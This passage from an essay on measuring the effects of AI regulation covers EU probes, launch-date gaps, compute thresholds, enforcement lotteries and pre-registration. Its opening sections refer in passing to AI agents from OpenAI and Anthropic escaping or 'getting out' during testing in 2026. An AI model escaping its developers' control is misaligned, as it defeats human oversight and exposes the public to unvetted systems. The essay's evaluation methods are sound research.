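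Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Any effect so far therefore comes from those requests and the threat of formal proceedings.

Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with developers who got fewer questions would not isolate that effect, because the Commission questioned the two companies about break-ins that had already happened. A company that has just had its worst summer for break-ins will probably have fewer in the winter, even if the Commission had asked it nothing.

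Whether a model is covered can also depend on the outcome being studied. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who said that the rules would not apply to a model during testing, but would apply if the model got out and affected the EU market. On that reading, a test model comes under the Act because it has escaped. Anyone comparing covered with uncovered test models would find that every covered one had escaped, and might wrongly conclude that regulation causes escapes.

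The public record up to early December 2026 is not enough to tell whether the powers made frontier models safer. Internal documents might be more informative than statistics. If a developer ordered outside testing in a July memo about Hugging Face, the August powers were not the reason. A budget request that cited the 3% fine would be some evidence that the powers did prompt the testing.

### Launch dates in Europe and America

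Developers sometimes release a model in Europe later than in the United States. The gap between the two dates is a promising outcome to study because events that delay both launches equally, such as a scandal or a training pause, do not change it. If gaps grew after August 2026, the Commission's powers would be a plausible cause.

The design assumes that the powers don't affect the American date and that nothing else specific to Europe affects the gap. Neither assumption is safe. A developer worried about fines may hold a model back everywhere until its paperwork is ready, which leaves the gap at zero. According to the dates given by Bonabi and colleagues, Bard and Claude reached parts of Europe months late, before the AI Act imposed any duties on them. Privacy law or a shortage of computing capacity can also delay a release.

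Leaving out models that never reach Europe can also make delays look shorter than they are. Suppose five models reached Europe with delays of 0, 0, 0, 14 and 90 days before the powers began. Of the next five, four had delays of 0, 10, 20 and 45 days, and one never launched in Europe. Without the missing model, the average delay falls from 20.8 to 18.75 days, so European launches seem to have sped up. The median is safer because the missing model can be counted as the longest delay. The median rises from 0 to 20 days.

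If the ten models came from three developers, the study still has only three independent companies. A longer gap also would not show whether the developer had spent the time fixing the model or filling in forms.

### Companies that signed the code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Comparing Meta with those five signatories cannot give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17.

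The main weakness is that companies chose whether to sign, and adding the smaller signatories wouldn't fix it. A company that already met the code's standards had little to lose by promising to meet them. Signing also brings legal certainty that other companies don't get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta may therefore have had more to fear from the August powers than Google did. If both companies improved equally, the code and the threat of enforcement may have worked equally well, or neither may have had any effect.

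The AI Act's duties bind developers whether or not they signed the code, so a difference between signers and non-signers would measure the code's effect rather than the Act's. A crude count of incidents would also make the code look dangerous, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the best-known break-ins of 2026, both signed it.

xAI's partial signature looks more useful, since an analyst could compare its safety practices with its copyright practices inside one company. But xAI chose the chapter, and probably chose the one it found easier to live with.

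### Companies near a threshold

Some duties start at a threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, New York's RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same figure for its heaviest duties. Using a regression discontinuity at such a threshold requires assuming that companies just above and just below it would otherwise have behaved alike.

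Too few developers are near the EU's compute threshold. If the largest models of 30 developers were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP, on average only about two would be within 25% of the threshold. Researchers might not know which two, because developers rarely publish their training compute.

Developers also have a reason to stay below the threshold. One that had planned to use $1.05\times10^{25}$ FLOP can avoid the heavier duties by training slightly less. If the developers who do this are the least interested in safety, the companies just below the threshold will be worse on safety than those just above it, even if the law has no effect. With hundreds of companies, a cluster just under the threshold would reveal the problem, but two companies are too few to form one.

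Revenue is harder to keep below a threshold, but AI companies can grow through the range near it very quickly. A company whose revenue triples every year goes from $400 million to $500 million in about two and a half months. It knows that the rule will soon cover it and should already be preparing, so companies just below the threshold may differ little from those just above it.

### Products with different deadlines

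Many more companies sell hiring software or medical devices than frontier models. The EU's duties will apply to hiring software from December 2027 and to medical devices eight months later. A study could compare the two products during those eight months, when both will be exposed to the same European economy and news. But this comparison assumes that they would have changed in the same way without the rules, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

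Older systems might provide a closer match. According to the compliance company Modulos, the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market ends on 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. An old hiring program could therefore become subject to the duties at a city government while the same program at a private company stays exempt. The main danger is spillover, since the vendor might update the program for all its customers.

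The effect of even a narrow product rule can easily be confused with that of another event. The EU's ban on tools that make intimate images of people without their consent began on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the Commission used a separate law on online services to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such tools (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)). If the tools disappear from these services, either the ban or the Commission's questions could be the reason. A comparison with services that weren't questioned would help, provided the tools don't just move there.

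Studies of product deadlines get their larger samples by covering ordinary software and apps. They can show whether rules of this general kind work, but a result for hiring software is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a safety duty.

### Dates to prepare for

Several start dates are still ahead, so researchers have time to collect a baseline.

| Date | What starts | What to record beforehand |
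|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 | Too late, except for documents and logs that survive from 2025 |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Days from discovering an incident to reporting it |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | Documentation of each old model still on sale |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Product launches, and error rates for different groups of applicants |
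| 2028 | Independent audits under Illinois' SB 315 | Results of an identical audit in 2027 |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Approvals, withdrawals and reported faults |

Most of these dates mark additions to existing law. Alston & Bird, writing before the RAISE Act's final text came out, put the act's deadline for reporting an incident at 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A change in January 2027 would therefore be the effect of shortening a deadline that companies already had.

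The American laws also reach nearly the same companies. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions. He expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If he is right, a comparison of states would find no effect even if the laws worked well.

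Researchers can still test specific predictions about when the laws should change behavior. Reporting should speed up around January 2027, when the shorter deadline starts, and outside audits should become more common around 2028, when Illinois requires them. If both happen on schedule, it's hard to think of a single scandal that would explain them. If reporting speeds up in 2028 and audits spread in 2027, the laws are a poor explanation for either. This approach doesn't need a comparison group of developers the laws don't cover, but researchers have to write the predictions down before 2027.

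Congress could also change when state laws apply. Dunne describes a draft federal law that would adopt much of the three states' approach and override other state laws. The date a law ends can be as useful for estimating its effects as the date it starts, as long as someone is still recording the outcome.

Researchers often have time to start recording developers' conduct before a state passes a law. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* reports that AI bills that became law took a median of ten months. But only 175 of the 1,116 state AI bills introduced from 2020 to 2025 had become law, so most baselines collected for a single bill would go unused. A general record of developers' conduct could provide a baseline for any of these bills.

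The Commission could supply part of such a record. It is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it ran a fixed set of tests on every leading model each quarter and published the results, researchers would have a baseline for every later rule. The Commission could add harder tests, but it would have to keep running the old ones unchanged.

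### Planning the study before the law starts

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) provide a useful model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which sets out a plan for evaluating India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The plan gives each of seven questions a method, an identifying assumption, outcomes and a data source. It has no results yet because the Act's main duties start in 2026 and 2027.

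To estimate the effect on profits, for example, they would use difference-in-differences to compare Indian firms with similar firms abroad as each phase of the law begins. Once the government announces which data handlers count as "significant", they propose using a regression discontinuity to estimate how the heavier duties on those handlers affect data breaches and product launches. They would use a synthetic control to estimate the effect on foreign investment and a randomized trial to test the design of consent forms.

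Two warnings in the plan also apply to frontier AI. First, the law takes effect while Indian firms are adopting generative AI, so the comparison firms must have experienced the same technology without the law. Second, the most important outcomes affect people outside the firms, so a study of company accounts will record the law's costs but miss its benefits.

Some of the plan is too optimistic. The parallel-trends assumption can't be tested with data from before the law, though Darapaneni and colleagues say it can. They also propose an event study of intermediaries that manage people's consent, which assumes that when each firm adopts one is unrelated to its outcomes. Firms with many complaints may well adopt first. The plan does state this assumption next to the method, which makes it easy to spot.

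They also set readers an exercise in pre-registration, which means publishing the outcome, comparison and test before seeing the data. Readers have to plan a study of the duties that start in May 2027, name three threats to it and say how they would deal with each.

Pre-registration matters most when many events happen at once. A researcher looking back at the summer of 2026 could choose among four start dates and five outcomes, which allows 20 different tests. If none of the events had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result, and the researcher could attribute it to an event in the table above.

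### Letting a lottery set the order

Regulators could make evaluation much easier by randomizing the order of enforcement. The duties would bind every company from the same day, and a lottery would decide only which companies the regulator examines first. The regulator would record the outcome for every company before the lottery, examine the first group, and then measure every company again before starting on the second. Because the groups would be random, the permutation test would no longer rest on a doubtful assumption.

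The AI Office may have missed a good opportunity to measure the effect of its letters in August 2026, when it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries. It could have picked 15 of 30 at random to write to first and written to the rest three months later. If 12 of the first 15 had published a summary by then and only 3 of the others had, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time. This comparison would estimate the effect of getting a letter three months earlier. The estimate would probably be too small, because the waiting companies would have heard about the letters.

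A lottery has less statistical power for frontier developers because there are so few of them. If a regulator randomly picks four of eight developers to audit first, there are 70 possible draws, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. Auditing two at a time in four waves raises the number of possible orders to 2,520, which allows much smaller p-values. But the developers still differ just as much from one another, so only a large effect would be detectable.

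Randomizing within each company gives a more precise estimate. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 test cases at each of eight developers and inspects a random half of them. With the same $\sigma_T$ of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between inspected and uninspected cases is about 0.45 points, compared with the earlier floor of 2.9 points, which more testing could not lower. But this design can't detect a change across the whole company. If a developer responded to inspections by improving everything, there would be no difference between its inspected and uninspected cases.

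A lottery could also decide which companies enter a regulatory sandbox, a program in which they develop AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Every EU member state must have at least one sandbox by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline. If more companies apply than a sandbox can take, drawing lots among those that qualify would be fair and would also create a comparison group.

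### Objections to random enforcement

The AI Office has to examine some companies before others, with or without a lottery. Lawfare cites a finding that its planned staff and budget look inadequate for the work ahead. A company that loses the draw could complain that a competitor in the same position gets an easier year, but a lottery gives each company the same chance and is easier to defend than an official's unexplained choice. This defense covers the order of inspections but not penalties, which should depend on what a company did.

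According to Mondaq, each formal request about a general-purpose model must state its legal basis and purpose. The purpose is to check compliance, so a request sent only to create a control group would be hard to justify legally. A request that does check compliance, but is sent on a randomly chosen date, should be easier to justify. The AI Office has less freedom with its own evaluations of models, because Mondaq describes these as a further step for when the information it has gathered is insufficient.

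Darapaneni and colleagues give a practical reason to prefer targeted audits. In their example, an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, and spots 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of catching a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Auditors would catch more faults by looking where faults are likely, and Darapaneni and colleagues favor starting with the most visible companies because others imitate those companies. But a regulator that audits only the companies it suspects never learns whether it suspects the right ones. It could find out by auditing some companies at random, much as tax authorities audit some returns at random to measure how much evasion their usual methods miss.

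The hardest objection to answer is the ethical one, that a regulator should not leave a dangerous developer alone for six months to preserve an experiment. The regulator can promise to examine any company immediately after a serious incident, regardless of the draw, and most people would insist on that. But this promise weakens the evaluation. In the summer of 2026, it would have removed OpenAI and Anthropic from a lottery of eight developers. Auditing three of the remaining six first leaves 20 possible draws, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.
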